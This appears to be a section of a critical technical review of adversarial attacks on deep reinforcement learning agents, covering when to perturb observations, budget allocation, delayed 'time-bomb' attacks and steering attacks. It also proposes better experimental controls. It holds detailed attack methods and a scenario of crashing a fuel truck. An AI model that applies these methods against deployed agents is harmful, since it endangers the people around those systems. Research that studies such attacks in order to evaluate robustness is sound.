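An experimenter can create a baseline with the same L1, L2 and L-infinity norms as the crafted perturbation by shuffling the perturbation's pixels, so that it no longer follows the gradient. But shuffling also breaks up patches of similar pixels, and a convolutional network may react more strongly to patches than to fine-grained noise. A mirror image of the perturbation would preserve the patches and could serve as a second baseline. Clipping can change the norms slightly, so the experimenter should measure them afterwards.

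The noise must also reach the same parts of the input at the same steps. If a crafted perturbation changes only the newest of four images and the noise changes each of the four just as strongly, the noise has twice the L2 norm. The noise should be redrawn at every step if the crafted perturbation changes at every step, and kept fixed if the perturbation is a fixed pattern.

The comparison should cover several perturbation sizes, including some at which random noise is harmless, because once noise alone makes a Pong agent lose every point, no crafted perturbation can lower its score further. It should also use the same victim throughout and report that agent's sensitivity to noise, since an agent that fails under any disturbance is a poor test of a surrogate's quality.

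Each attack should start from the same set of game states. If the starting state accounts for 90% of the variance in return and affects every attack equally, comparing runs with the same starting state reduces the smallest difference that 20 runs can reliably detect from about 0.9 to 0.3 standard deviations. Reporting both flip rate and return for these runs would also show whether an attack that doesn't lower the return fails to change actions or changes the wrong ones.

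## Choosing which time steps to attack

An attacker who can perturb only a few steps of an episode has to choose which ones. Lin and colleagues pose an optimisation problem in which the attacker, to avoid detection, can perturb at most Γ steps, far fewer than the episode contains. Their heuristic decides when to attack separately from which perturbation to add.

For a single attack, the timing should depend on the cost of the mistake, which is the difference in Q-value between the victim's preferred action $a$ and the action $a'$ that the perturbation causes. In the notation of Schott and colleagues, where $Q^\pi$ assumes that the victim follows its policy $\pi$ afterwards, this is

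$$\ell(s,a') = Q^\pi(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,a').$$

As in the earlier three-step example, the attacker should look for the step where the damage from a mistake, multiplied by the chance of causing that mistake, is highest. Attackers rarely know how much damage a mistake would do, so published timing rules use a substitute, such as the victim's confidence or a forecast of the damage.

### The strategically-timed attack

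Lin and colleagues' strategically-timed attack uses a preference score, which is the gap between the probabilities of the victim's most and least likely actions:

$$c(s_t) = \max_a \pi(a\mid s_t) - \min_a \pi(a\mid s_t).$$

The score is 0.85 for three actions with probabilities (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and 0.01 for (0.34, 0.33, 0.33). The attacker perturbs the observation whenever the score reaches a threshold β. The reasoning is that a well-trained agent spreads its probability evenly when all actions are equally good and concentrates it when one action is important. For DQN agents, the attacker computes the score from the softmax of the Q-values.

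At each chosen step, the attacker tries to make the victim take the action it rates lowest. Lin and colleagues used the optimisation method from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, which searches for a small change that produces a chosen output. They stopped the search once the largest pixel change was below 0.007, a little under two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image. The attacker needs the victim's network both to compute the score and to find the change.

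The team attacked A3C and DQN agents in five Atari games: Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Qbert and Chopper Command. On average, attacking 25% of the steps lowered the return as much as the uniform attack did.

That figure is somewhat favourable to the method. The researchers tried several thresholds and reported the lowest attack rate that matched the uniform attack, whereas a real attacker must choose β in advance. Returns also have a minimum, so once a partial attack makes a Pong agent lose every point, attacking the remaining steps adds nothing. The paper does not report a comparison with attacks on a random quarter of the steps, which would have shown how much of the result came from the score.

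The threshold also does not enforce the limit Γ. An attacker could stop after Γ attacks, but might then use them all on the first steps that pass the threshold and have none left for a later step where an attack would do more damage.

DQN agents were more vulnerable than A3C agents in most of the games, though not in Pong. Lin and colleagues suggest that stronger agents may be more robust, since A3C generally plays better. But the attacker computed the score differently for the two kinds of agent, so the attacks on DQN may have been better timed.

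### What the victim's confidence leaves out

A policy that gives its top action a probability of 0.99 at every step has almost the same score at each one, so the attacker can't use the score to choose when to attack. The score also depends on how the game lists its actions. Kos and Song point out that Pong has six actions but only three different effects, because some actions are duplicates. Suppose a policy moves up with probability 0.9 and gives 0.025 to each of the four actions that do something else. The score is 0.90 if the policy puts all 0.9 on one "up" action and nothing on its duplicate, but 0.425 if it divides the 0.9 equally between them, although the paddle moves the same way in both cases.

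High confidence also makes an action harder to flip. In the toy policy from the start of this report, a perturbation of 0.1 per input can lower the score $z$ by at most 0.4, so it can stop the agent from moving up only if the probability of "up" is below about 0.60 (a preference score below 0.20). An attacker who set the preference-score threshold at 0.5 would perturb only steps where the attack must fail. Lin and colleagues evidently flipped enough confident decisions because they could perturb thousands of pixels using the victim's own gradients. Black-box attackers have weaker perturbations, so they are more likely to select steps where they can't change the action.

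Confidence also does not show that an action matters. If two actions are equally good, a policy can choose the same one every time without losing reward. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found this problem in the driving simulator TORCS. In one run, the preference score pointed to attacking from step 65 to step 95, while the car was driving straight, but the car was easiest to crash near a corner, from step 105 to step 135. They attribute this to the agent earning more reward on the straight, which makes it strongly prefer its chosen action there even though a mistake does little harm.

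The score doesn't apply at all to a policy that outputs a single steering angle, since such a policy has no action probabilities.

### Scores based on value estimates

Kos and Song timed their attacks by the value that the victim's critic assigned to the current state. They attacked an A3C agent in Pong and perturbed a frame only if its value, computed before the perturbation, was above 1.4, aiming to disrupt the agent when it was close to winning a point. This rule perturbed about 120 frames per episode. It did much more damage than perturbing every tenth frame, or about 125 per episode, using FGSM with the same L-infinity budget of 0.001.

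Since the number and size of the perturbations were nearly the same, the difference most likely came from the timing. This is better evidence that timing matters than Lin and colleagues' comparison with the uniform attack, although it covers only one game and one algorithm. The attacker needs the critic's output as well as the policy's gradients, but an A3C agent does not need its critic to choose actions, so a deployed agent may not compute the critic's output.

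A high value means that the victim's prospects are good, but they may not depend on its next action. For example, a Pong agent that has just hit a winning shot has a high value, but its next action cannot change the result of the rally.

Xiao and colleagues instead propose choosing steps by the variance of the Q-values across the available actions. They claim that if the variance is higher at one step than at another, attacking the first step leaves the victim with an equal or lower expected return. An example with four actions contradicts this claim. The Q-values (1, 1, 0, 0) have a variance of 0.33 and a worst possible loss of 1. The Q-values (1.1, 0.55, 0.55, 0) have a lower variance, 0.20, but a greater worst possible loss, 1.1.

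The proof rules out such cases by assuming that the earlier of the two steps it compares has a larger range of Q-values as well as a higher variance. The range is the gap between the Q-values of the best and worst actions, which is the value lost through the worst mistake. Assuming a larger range makes the variance unnecessary to the proof. Even a larger range does not guarantee a larger loss if the attack causes some other mistake. For example, with Q-values of (1, 1, 0, 0), switching the victim from its first action to its second loses no value.

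The claim also leaves out discounting. The proof uses the return from the start of the episode, where a loss at step $t$ is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a loss 100 steps later must be 2.7 times as large to reduce this return equally. Xiao and colleagues require in the proof that the two steps be close together or the later loss be large enough, but they don't state this condition in the claim.

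Which step to attack can depend on the score used. The table shows four possible steps, each with four actions. Its preference scores are computed from the Q-values using softmax with a temperature of 1, the setting Lin and colleagues used for DQN.

| Q-values | Highest value | Variance | Preference score | Cost of the worst action | Cost of the second-best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
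| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1, 0.55, 0.55, 0 | 1.1 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 1.1 | 0.55 |

A rule based on value would attack the step with Q-values (5, 5, 5, 5), where every action is equally good and changing the action does no harm. A rule based on variance would attack (1, 1, 0, 0), and one based on the preference score would attack (1, 0, 0, 0). An attacker who can cause any action should choose (1.1, 0.55, 0.55, 0), where the worst action loses 1.1, but one who can only push the victim to its second choice should choose (1, 0, 0, 0), where that choice loses 1. Anyone who can read the Q-values can calculate these losses directly and doesn't need the other scores.

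Xiao and colleagues used variance to select the frames from which they computed a perturbation. From the first $k$ frames of an episode, they took the 20% with either the highest or the lowest variance and used these to compute the fixed pattern described in the previous section. In TORCS, patterns from high-variance frames did more damage, possibly because gradients from such frames generalise better to the rest of the episode. Both versions of the attack perturbed the same steps, so the experiment does not test the paper's claim about timing.

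*Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Pan and Cambria, 2022) reports that some attackers do the opposite and wait for low variance, but it does not name the papers concerned. Flips between actions with similar Q-values are easier to cause but harm the agent less, so the better choice depends partly on how strong the attacker's perturbations are.

### Predicting the damage before attacking

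The critical point attack, which Sun and colleagues introduced, estimates the consequences of a mistake before causing it. The attacker first trains a prediction model, which takes a state and an action and outputs the next state. It also needs a danger measure $T(s)$, written by hand for each task. At every step $t$, the attacker

1. uses the prediction model and the victim's policy to predict the state $M$ steps ahead without an attack;
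2. goes through the possible sequences of $N$ forced actions, lets the victim's policy choose the remaining $M-N$ actions, and predicts the state that each sequence leads to;
3. attacks if a predicted state $s'_{t+M}$ satisfies $|T(s'_{t+M}) - T(s_{t+M})| > \Delta$, where Δ is a threshold, and otherwise waits for the next step.

In TORCS, the danger measure is the car's distance from the centre of the road. The attacker considers 200 steering angles for a single forced action and looks three steps ahead. In one example, no angle at step 36 would move the car far enough to justify an attack, but one at step 64 would put it in danger by step 67. When the researchers tried the attacks in the simulator, the method's predictions of the critical moments were 81.5% accurate.

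For Pong and Breakout, the danger measure is the distance between the ball and the paddle multiplied by the probability that the ball is heading for the edge the agent defends. Two forced actions were enough to make the agent miss the ball.

Writing a danger measure requires knowledge of the task, so Sun and colleagues also trained an "antagonist", a policy that decides at each step whether to attack and which action to make the victim take. Its reward is the negative of the victim's reward, and it can attack at most $N$ times per episode. The table gives the number of attacked steps each method needed to do serious damage. Dashes mark combinations with no reported count.

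| Task | Critical point attack | Antagonist | Preference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Breakout | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| TORCS | 1 | – | about 80 |
| Inverted Pendulum | – | 2 | – |
| Hopper | – | 1 | – |
| HalfCheetah | – | 5 | – |
| Walker2d | – | 3 | – |

Sun and colleagues compare their one or two steps with the 25% of an episode reported by Lin and colleagues, but these numbers measure different things. Two forced actions make a Pong agent miss one ball, and it has to miss 21 to lose the game. In Sun and colleagues' own test, the preference score needed six steps, or 9% of the total, which implies that the test covered only about 67 steps. The fair comparison in Pong is two steps against six. The advantage in TORCS is much larger, because Sun and colleagues' attack needed one step against about 80, or 20% of a 400-step episode.

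The danger calculation takes the absolute difference, so it wrongly counts steering a car from the edge of the road back to the centre as damage. The published algorithm also returns the first sequence of actions that passes the threshold, although the text describes choosing the most damaging one. It does not check whether waiting would allow a better attack.

The attacker needs extensive access to the victim, using its policy to predict its behaviour and its network's gradients to force particular actions. The researchers trained the prediction models on about 20 million frames sampled while the victim was learning, and for the Atari games they used the console's memory instead of the screen. They also chose a perturbation method that they describe as successful on every input. If each forced action instead had an independent 30% chance of success, a two-step attack would work as planned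 in 9% of attempts.

The attacker has to train the antagonist by running the victim in its environment, for 8 million frames in the robot tasks, but doesn't need a prediction model or a danger measure. The antagonist's input is the current state and doesn't include the number of attacks left, so it cannot become more selective as they run out.

### A learned rule for when to attack

Li and colleagues also train a policy to choose the timing, but leave the choice of perturbation to a standard method such as FGSM or PGD. At each step, their attacker either perturbs the image or does nothing. Its reward is

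$$r = \tfrac12\,(f - u) + \tfrac12\, d,$$

where $f$ is the share of attacks that flip the action, $u$ is the share of steps attacked, and $d$ is the victim's loss of return on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker can read the victim's parameters, which it uses to compute the perturbations.

The researchers use the same formula to compare timing rules. With PGD, the learned rule averaged 0.86 over five Atari games, compared with 0.76 for the preference score and 0.70 for a baseline they call uniform. An attack on every step could score at most 0.5, so this baseline must have skipped some steps, presumably at random. If so, the comparison suggests that the preference score is better than random timing on average, although it did slightly worse than the baseline in Ms. Pac-Man and Fishing Derby.

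Comparing attacks by the formula used to train one of them favours that attack. The formula also gives nearly 0.5 to an attacker who flips one action and causes no loss. Timing policies scored between 0.04 and 0.64 in games they had not trained on. The scores around 0.5 therefore do not show that the policies found damaging moments, though Li and colleagues see some ability to transfer in them.

The choice of perturbation mattered more than the timing in Pong, since good timing is of little use if the attacker cannot change the agent's action at the chosen step. Replacing PGD with the method that Lin and colleagues used lowered the learned rule's score from 0.98 to 0.15. With PGD, even the uniform baseline scored 0.81.

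### Spreading a budget over several steps

An attacker may face a limit on the total size of its changes rather than on how many it makes. *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Ghadai and colleagues, 2019) studies this problem for an attacker who changes the victim's actions directly, for example by altering the thrust of a simulated spacecraft. The paper's look-ahead attack has a total budget $B$ for a window of $H$ steps.

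The attacker copies the victim and its environment, and runs the copy forward to the end of the window. At each simulated step, it uses gradients to calculate the change it would make to the action if the budget were unlimited. It then scales the changes down to fit the budget $B$, makes only the change for the current step, and subtracts its size from the budget. At the next step, it plans again for the rest of the window. When the window ends, a new one begins with a full budget.

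Suppose the unrestricted changes for five steps have sizes (0.5, 0.5, 3, 1, 0) and the budget is 3. One way to scale them down is to subtract the same amount from every size and replace negative results with zero. Subtracting 0.5 gives

$$(0,\ 0,\ 2.5,\ 0.5,\ 0),$$

which adds up to 3. An attacker that divides the budget equally can use at most 0.6 per step. It would make changes of (0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0), wasting part of the budget on the first two steps and leaving 0.8 unspent.

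Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches on a PPO agent in Lunar Lander, over ten episodes per setting. With a budget of 3 across five steps, only the look-ahead attack lowered the agent's reward. With a budget of 5, the equal-division attack also lowered it, but by less. The look-ahead attack's advantage shrank once the budget was large enough for both attacks to succeed. Spreading the same budget over ten steps generally made the attacks weaker. The look-ahead attack was also generally stronger in a two-legged walking task and on three other simulated robots.

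The two attacks have the same total budget but different limits on a single step. With a window of five steps, the look-ahead attack can make one change five times as large as an attack that divides the budget equally. It may lose much of this advantage if a defender checks the size of each change or a motor physically limits it.

For a PPO victim, the attack allocates its budget according to how the probability of the chosen action responds to a change, because it has no direct access to future reward. Lee and colleagues assume that likely actions lead to high reward, so their attack shares a weakness with the preference score. For the DQN-type agents in their experiments, they use Q-values, which are closer to the actual loss of reward.

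The attacker needs the victim's network, its training environment and control over its actions. The implementation brings a simulated copy of the environment to the current state by replaying every earlier action in the episode, which adds about 500,000 steps to an episode of 1,000. The copy also starts from the same random seed as the real environment, so it can reproduce random events that have not happened yet. Lee and colleagues leave attacking observations in the same way to future work.

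### Timing from recordings alone

A passive observer cannot see the victim's probabilities, values or network. It could compute a preference score from its surrogate's probabilities, but these measure how predictable an action is, not how much harm a mistake would do. If the victim always takes its top-rated action, a perfect surrogate would predict every action with certainty, and the score would be 1 at every step. A more accurate surrogate's confidence would therefore reveal less about when to attack.

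An imperfect surrogate might lead the observer to attack at the wrong moments, because the victim's most predictable actions may not be the ones that matter. A Pong agent may behave in the same predictable way whenever the ball is travelling away from it, when mistakes have little effect. A sudden change of direction as the ball arrives is harder to predict and may decide the point. If the victim samples its actions at random, an accurate surrogate would learn the victim's own action probabilities, and the observer could then use the same score as Lin and colleagues, with the same weaknesses.

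Recordings of rewards help more because they contain information about lost reward. With these recordings, the snooping attacker of Inkawhich and colleagues could look one step ahead, and its timing worked better than random timing.

An observer could try to look further ahead by adapting the critical point attack, replacing the victim's policy with a surrogate and training the prediction model on recordings. The short horizon would help because the surrogate's errors would have few steps to accumulate. If errors were independent, a surrogate with 97% accuracy, like Zhao and colleagues' in Pong, would predict three actions in a row correctly 91% of the time. Predicting what happens after a forced mistake would be harder, because recordings rarely show this.

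In some tasks, the observer could write a timing rule using only the observations and some knowledge of the task, without a model of the victim. In Pong, it could attack when the ball is close to the agent's paddle and moving towards it. In a driving task, it could attack as the car approaches a corner, where Sun and colleagues found the agent most vulnerable. Such a rule does not identify the most harmful action, but it would be a useful baseline. Comparing it with a rule learned from recordings, at the same number of attacks, would show how much the recordings improve the timing.

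## Perturbing now to change a later action

A well-timed perturbation usually causes harm immediately or within a few steps. Zhao and colleagues also describe a time-bomb attack, in which the attacker perturbs one observation to change the victim's action at a chosen later step. In their example, an attacker wants a driverless truck full of explosive fuel to crash in five seconds because they need that time to get away.

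The attacker uses the surrogate that forecasts the victim's next ten actions. If $J_n$ is the surrogate's loss on its forecast for $n$ steps ahead, the FGSM perturbation is

$$\delta_t = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{o_t} J_n\big), \qquad n = 0, 1, \dots, 9.$$

With $n = 0$, this is an ordinary attack on the current action. With a larger $n$, the attacker still changes only the image at step $t$. The longest delay is nine steps, or 0.6 seconds for an agent that makes 15 decisions a second. A delay of five seconds would require a forecast 75 steps ahead.

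Changing the surrogate's forecast is easier than changing the victim's later action. The surrogate learned from undisturbed play, in which the image always matches the true state of the game. If the ball is higher in the image, it is also higher in the game, and the victim may still be reacting to it nine steps later. A perturbation alters the image without moving the ball. Once the victim receives only clean images again, the perturbation can affect its actions only if it has already changed a move, and the surrogate's recordings contain no examples of that.

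### Results on A2C and Rainbow agents

Zhao and colleagues trained the surrogate on recordings of a DQN agent and attacked agents trained with A2C and Rainbow on the same game, without any recordings of the victims' own play. The L-infinity budget was 0.3. The table shows how often the attacked action changed, as a percentage averaged over 20 runs. The last column is the mean of the nine published figures for later actions.

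| Game | Method | Victim | Current action | Actions 1 to 9 steps later | Mean for later actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | PGD | Rainbow | 62 | 6 to 28 | 14 |
| Pong | PGD | A2C | 68 | 50 to 76 | 65 |
| Pong | FGSM | Rainbow | 57 | 10 to 26 | 16 |
| Pong | FGSM | A2C | 61 | 52 to 70 | 62 |
| Space Invaders | PGD | Rainbow | 93 | 48 to 89 | 74 |
| Space Invaders | PGD | A2C | 70 | 79 to 89 | 84 |
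| Space Invaders | FGSM | Rainbow | 57 | 4 to 16 | 9 |
| Space Invaders | FGSM | A2C | 89 | 77 to 83 | 79 |

The delay made little difference for the A2C agents. In Space Invaders under PGD, later actions changed more often than the current one. The Rainbow agents' later actions mostly stayed the same, except in Space Invaders under PGD.

Zhao and colleagues say that the attack works better on A2C because Rainbow is a more complex algorithm, but they do not test this explanation. They also conclude that Pong is harder to sabotage than Space Invaders, which is not true of the Rainbow agents under FGSM. One draft of their preprint attributes the supposed difference to Pong's much simpler physics, another attributes it to Pong's much harder physics, and the peer-reviewed version gives neither explanation.

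The precision of the percentages is unknown because the paper does not give the number of attacks. Many of the percentages are not multiples of 5, so each of the 20 runs must have included more than one attack. Repeated attacks within one game are also less informative than the same number in separate games.

### The size of the perturbation

Zhao and colleagues do not state the pixel scale for the budget of 0.3, but it is presumably 0 to 1, the scale they use for the norms of their sample image. On that scale, a change of 0.3 is about 77 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image, and 43 times the limit of 0.007 in Lin and colleagues' attacks.

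An attacker with this budget can hide an object by brightening the background and darkening the object, if their brightness differs by at most 0.6. A ball of brightness 0.9 on a background of 0.4 disappears if both become 0.65. The attacker can also draw a false ball. When Zhao and colleagues raised the budget above 0.7, they changed actions in more than 70% of attempts for every agent and game. But a budget of 0.5 is enough to turn any image uniform grey, so the attacker could have hidden the whole image from the victim for that step.

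If FGSM changes every pixel of an 84 × 84 image by 0.3, the perturbation has an L2 norm of 25.2, ignoring clipping. The time-bomb attack therefore perturbs its one image about 30 times as strongly as the attack in the reward experiments perturbed each image. There, an L2 norm of 0.8 was enough to make the Pong agent fail, although the attacker perturbed the images repeatedly.

Zhao and colleagues say their sample image was used in a successful time-bomb attack and describe its perturbation as imperceptible. The largest pixel change is 0.01, a thirtieth of the budget in the table. FGSM uses its full budget wherever the gradient is not zero, so its perturbations in the table must have been far more visible. The sample shows that a small perturbation worked at least once, but they report no success rates for perturbations of that size.

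### How often later actions would change anyway

After a single flipped action, the victim may choose different actions for the rest of the game. A step-by-step comparison with an undisturbed game will then show many differences, even if nobody planned them.

A simple calculation gives the rate to expect. Suppose the two games have drifted so far apart that the victim's actions at a given step are independent, but it still uses each action $i$ with the same overall frequency $p_i$. Both games then have action $i$ at that step with probability $p_i^2$, so the probability that the actions differ is

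$$D = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2 .$$

For six equally common actions, $D = 1 - 6 \times (1/6)^2 = 0.83$. For three actions with frequencies 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, $D = 1 - (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 0.62$.

These figures are close to the results for the A2C agents, whose later actions changed in 79 to 84% of attacks in Space Invaders and 62 to 65% in Pong. Both games have six actions. The match may be a coincidence, because Zhao and colleagues do not report how often the agents used each action. Still, success rates of 60 to 80% are not by themselves evidence of a timed effect, because random noise that changed an early action could also produce them.

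The published table has no row for random noise. The preprint plots the same experiment, but neither its text nor its captions mention a noise curve. Zhao and colleagues still conclude that their perturbations have "one advantage over random jamming", which is that they can trigger misbehaviour at a specific later time. Their earlier finding, that crafted perturbations flip more actions than noise, comes from ordinary attacks on Cartpole and so does not support this conclusion.

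Whether two games drift apart depends on the agent and the task. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied seven simulated control tasks without any randomness. They changed the state by a distance of 0.0001 and measured how quickly the disturbed and undisturbed versions separated. For small differences, the distance after $t$ steps grows roughly as

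$$d_t \approx d_0\, e^{\lambda t},$$

where $\lambda$ is the maximal Lyapunov exponent. A positive exponent means that the two versions separate, and a negative one that they come together again.

In the four walking and running tasks, the exponent was positive for agents trained with any of the three algorithms. In one example, changing the angle of a walking robot's torso by 0.0005 degrees led to clearly different movements after 50 steps. In three simpler tasks, including two versions of Cartpole, agents trained with SAC or TD3 had negative exponents and recovered from the disturbance, but those trained with Dreamer V3 did not recover in the same way. A controller that took no actions had an exponent of zero in every task, so the trained policies, and not the simulated physics alone, caused the separation.

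Young and Pugeault changed the true state, whereas a time-bomb attack changes only an image. Their tasks also have continuous actions, and the divergence in the torso example took longer than nine steps. With an exponent of 0.1 per step, nine steps would multiply a difference by only about 2.5. In an Atari game, however, a flipped action can create a large difference immediately. Young and Pugeault's experiments make it plausible that one arbitrary disturbance changes many later actions, but they do not give the rate for Pong or Space Invaders.

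### What the Rainbow results add

The low figures for Rainbow show that a perturbation does not always make later actions diverge. In Pong, PGD changed the agent's current action in 62% of attacks aimed at it, but attacks aimed at later actions succeeded only 14% of the time on average. The agent may have returned to its original course, as the simple control agents did. It may also have used one action most of the time, in which case even two unrelated games would often have matching actions. For instance, if an agent chooses one of two actions 92.5% of the time, two independent choices differ only 14% of the time.

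The Space Invaders results are harder to explain by divergence alone. If later actions changed only after the current action flipped, and at the same rate $D$ whichever method caused the flip, then FGSM and PGD should give similar values of $D$ for the same agent and game. FGSM changed the current action in 57% of attacks and later actions in 8.7%, which gives $D = 0.087/0.57 \approx 0.15$. For PGD, the figures were 93% and 73.7%, which gives $D \approx 0.79$.

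The calculation assumes that perturbations aimed at later steps flip the current action as often as those aimed at the current step, which may be false because each delay has its own perturbation. PGD's perturbations for later steps may have flipped an early action nearly every time and FGSM's only rarely, in which case ordinary divergence could still explain the result.

Either way, the difference can't be due to PGD making larger changes, because both methods had the same budget and FGSM generally uses more of it. The direction of the perturbation seems to have mattered for this agent. This is the best evidence in the table that crafted perturbations have effects that arbitrary ones would not, but it does not show that the attacker can choose which later action changes.

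### Sampled actions and stored images

Some of the changes could have happened without any attack. An A2C victim that samples its actions may choose differently when it meets the same situation twice. With action probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, two independent samples differ 62% of the time, even at the current step.

Zhao and colleagues switch off random exploration, which may mean that their A2C agents always take the most likely action, but they do not say so. If the agents instead sample their actions, that would help explain why the A2C figures are high and almost flat across delays. Random events in the game could have a similar effect. They reset the game's random seed for every episode but do not say whether each attacked game used the same seed as an unattacked one.

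Zhao and colleagues also do not say how they determined which action the victim would have taken without the attack. The sound method is to replay the game from the same point without the perturbation. If they used the surrogate's forecast instead, every wrong forecast could have counted as a successful attack. This would matter because the surrogate had learned from a DQN agent, and they do not report how well it predicted the A2C and Rainbow agents.

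Frame stacking creates another difficulty. Zhao and colleagues write that all observations after the attack are clean, but this is true only of new images. If the victim stacks four images, the altered one remains part of its input for three more decisions:

| Decision | Images in the policy's input | Altered image |
|---|---|---|
| $t$ | $o_{t-3},\ o_{t-2},\ o_{t-1},\ o_t+\delta_t$ | Newest |
| $t+1$ | $o_{t-2},\ o_{t-1},\ o_t+\delta_t,\ o_{t+1}$ | Second newest |
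| $t+2$ | $o_{t-1},\ o_t+\delta_t,\ o_{t+1},\ o_{t+2}$ | Third newest |
| $t+3$ | $o_t+\delta_t,\ o_{t+1},\ o_{t+2},\ o_{t+3}$ | Oldest |
| $t+4$ | $o_{t+1},\ o_{t+2},\ o_{t+3},\ o_{t+4}$ | Gone |

At delays of one to three steps, the perturbation can therefore change the action directly, even if the game has not diverged. This does not seem to be the main cause of the later changes, because if it were, the success rate should fall from the fourth step on. Instead, the average for delays of four to nine steps is at most 4 percentage points below the average for delays of one to three in every row of the published table, and in several rows it is higher.

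The stored image may still have started the divergence, since it gives the attacker several chances to change an action. If the image has an independent 30% chance of flipping each of the four decisions, the probability of at least one flip is $1 - 0.7^4$, or 76%. A single flip may be enough to change the rest of the game.

### Changing an action and choosing it

The attacker in the truck example needs the truck to drive normally for five seconds and then make a particular mistake. The experiment tests neither condition, because it counts any change to the action at step $t+n$ as a success, even if earlier actions also changed.

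A diagram in the preprint shows the victim leaving its original path immediately after the perturbation and reaching the changed action by a different route. A truck that did this might swerve straight away. To show a delay, an experiment would have to measure how often the actions between $t$ and $t+n$ stayed the same.

Counting any change as a success can also make the attacker's control look much greater than it is. Suppose the victim uses six actions equally often and the games have become unrelated. An attacker with no control over the later action would still change it 83% of the time, but would get the action it wanted only 17% of the time.

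In Pong, changing the agent's action may have no effect, because each movement has two equivalent actions. If all six actions are equally common, two independent choices differ 83% of the time but move the paddle differently only 67% of the time, so one in five changes of action would leave the movement the same.

Zhao and colleagues observe that sending the agent along a different path often barely changes its score. They give no scores for the time-bomb experiment, but if they are right, many of the changed actions were probably just other ways to play well, and "misbehave" is too strong a word for them. To judge a time-bomb attack on a robot or a truck, an evaluator would have to check whether the intended event happened at the intended time.

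### Controls that would settle the matter

A better experiment would save the game at many points and run several continuations from each, using the same random numbers wherever possible.

- Two runs without a perturbation would show how often the victim's actions differ anyway.
- Runs with random noise, and with a shuffled copy of the crafted perturbation, would show how often an arbitrary disturbance changes later actions.
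- In another run, the experimenter would show the victim clean images but force it to take the wrong action that the perturbation had caused at step $t$. If later actions changed just as often, the single wrong move would explain the effect.
- A further run would replace the altered image in the stack with the clean one after the first decision, which would remove its direct influence on the next three.

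These controls test whether a crafted perturbation changes later actions more often than other disturbances do. To test whether an attacker can choose which later action changes, the experimenter would craft a perturbation for each of the ten delays and record all ten actions after each perturbation. The results would form a 10 × 10 grid, with a row for each targeted step and a column for each measured step. Zhao and colleagues report only the diagonal, where the targeted and measured steps are the same.

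Suppose perturbations aimed at step 5 change the action at that step in 80% of attempts, while those aimed at the other nine steps change the step 5 action in 78%. Aiming at step 5 then raises the rate by only two percentage points. If the second figure were 20%, the attack would clearly be selective.

Detecting small differences would require many more trials. A standard test needs about 360 independent attacks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 70%. Starting both groups from the same saved games would usually reduce this number.

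The experiment should also include targeted attacks, in which the attacker chooses the later action in advance. Their success rate should be compared with how often the victim takes that action at that step after random noise. Repeating the experiment at several perturbation budgets, including 0.01, would show whether any selective effect remains when the perturbation is hard to see.

### Steering the victim at every step

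Lin and colleagues had already proposed a different way to cause a chosen later event. Their enchanting attack tries to lead the victim from its current state to a target state $H$ steps later, and it perturbs every observation along the way. At each step, the attacker

1. samples 2,000 possible sequences of actions and uses a video prediction model to predict the final image for each;
2. keeps the 400 sequences whose final images are closest to the target image, samples new sequences that resemble them, and repeats this process for five rounds in all;
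3. computes a perturbation that makes the victim take the first action of the best sequence;
4. waits for the victim to act, and then plans again from the new state.

An attacker that plans again at every step can correct for failed perturbations and wrong predictions, which the time-bomb attacker cannot do after the first step.

To choose targets without favouring easy ones, Lin and colleagues saved the game at ten points in an episode and played $H$ random actions from each. Each resulting state became a target. They then restored the saved game and tried to lead the victim to that state. They tested horizons of 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 and 120 steps on A3C and DQN agents in five Atari games.

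For horizons below 40 steps, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in Ms. Pac-Man, Pong and Qbert. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where several enemies move at random and the video model's predictions were less accurate. The paper shows the success rates for individual horizons only as curves. If there was one attempt from each of the ten starting points, 70% is seven successes out of ten, with a 95% confidence interval of about 35 to 93%.

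Lin and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if the final image was within a fixed distance of the target image. The enchanting attack also lacks a baseline, since they do not report how often the victim came that close without an attack. That could easily happen when the target is only a few steps away. But the test is in principle much more demanding, because the attacker has to bring the victim to a state chosen in advance, and most random departures from the original path would miss it.

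Only the third step of the procedure needs white-box access, because Lin and colleagues use the victim's network to find a perturbation that causes the planned action. The video model and the planner need no information about the victim. However, the video model takes actions as input, so its training data must include the actions someone took in the game.

A black-box attacker could try to compute the perturbations on a surrogate instead. The perturbations would then have to make the agent take particular actions, which is harder than just changing its action. If each of 20 planned actions had a 90% chance of working and all of them had to work, the plan would succeed only 12% of the time. Replanning should improve on this, since a missed action would not necessarily ruin the attack.

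Zhao and colleagues' time-bomb attack lets the attacker freely choose the delay, but it has no target state, no plan and no way to correct the victim's course. It is therefore doubtful that it is a general case of the enchanting attack, as they claim.

### Robots that commit to several actions at once

Some newer robot policies give an attacker a more direct way to affect later actions. Instead of choosing one action for each image, they output a short sequence called an action chunk:

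$$(a_t,\, a_{t+1},\, \dots,\, a_{t+H-1}) = \pi(o_t).$$

*ActFovea* (2026), which concerns robot policies that combine camera images with written instructions, notes that predicting actions in chunks reduces how often the policy has to run and helps produce coherent movement. The robot also carries out several actions before it looks at the scene again, so altering the image at time $t$ can change the action at $t+5$ directly, without first sending the robot along a different path. The attacker does not need to forecast how the policy will respond to later images, because the policy chooses that action before receiving them.

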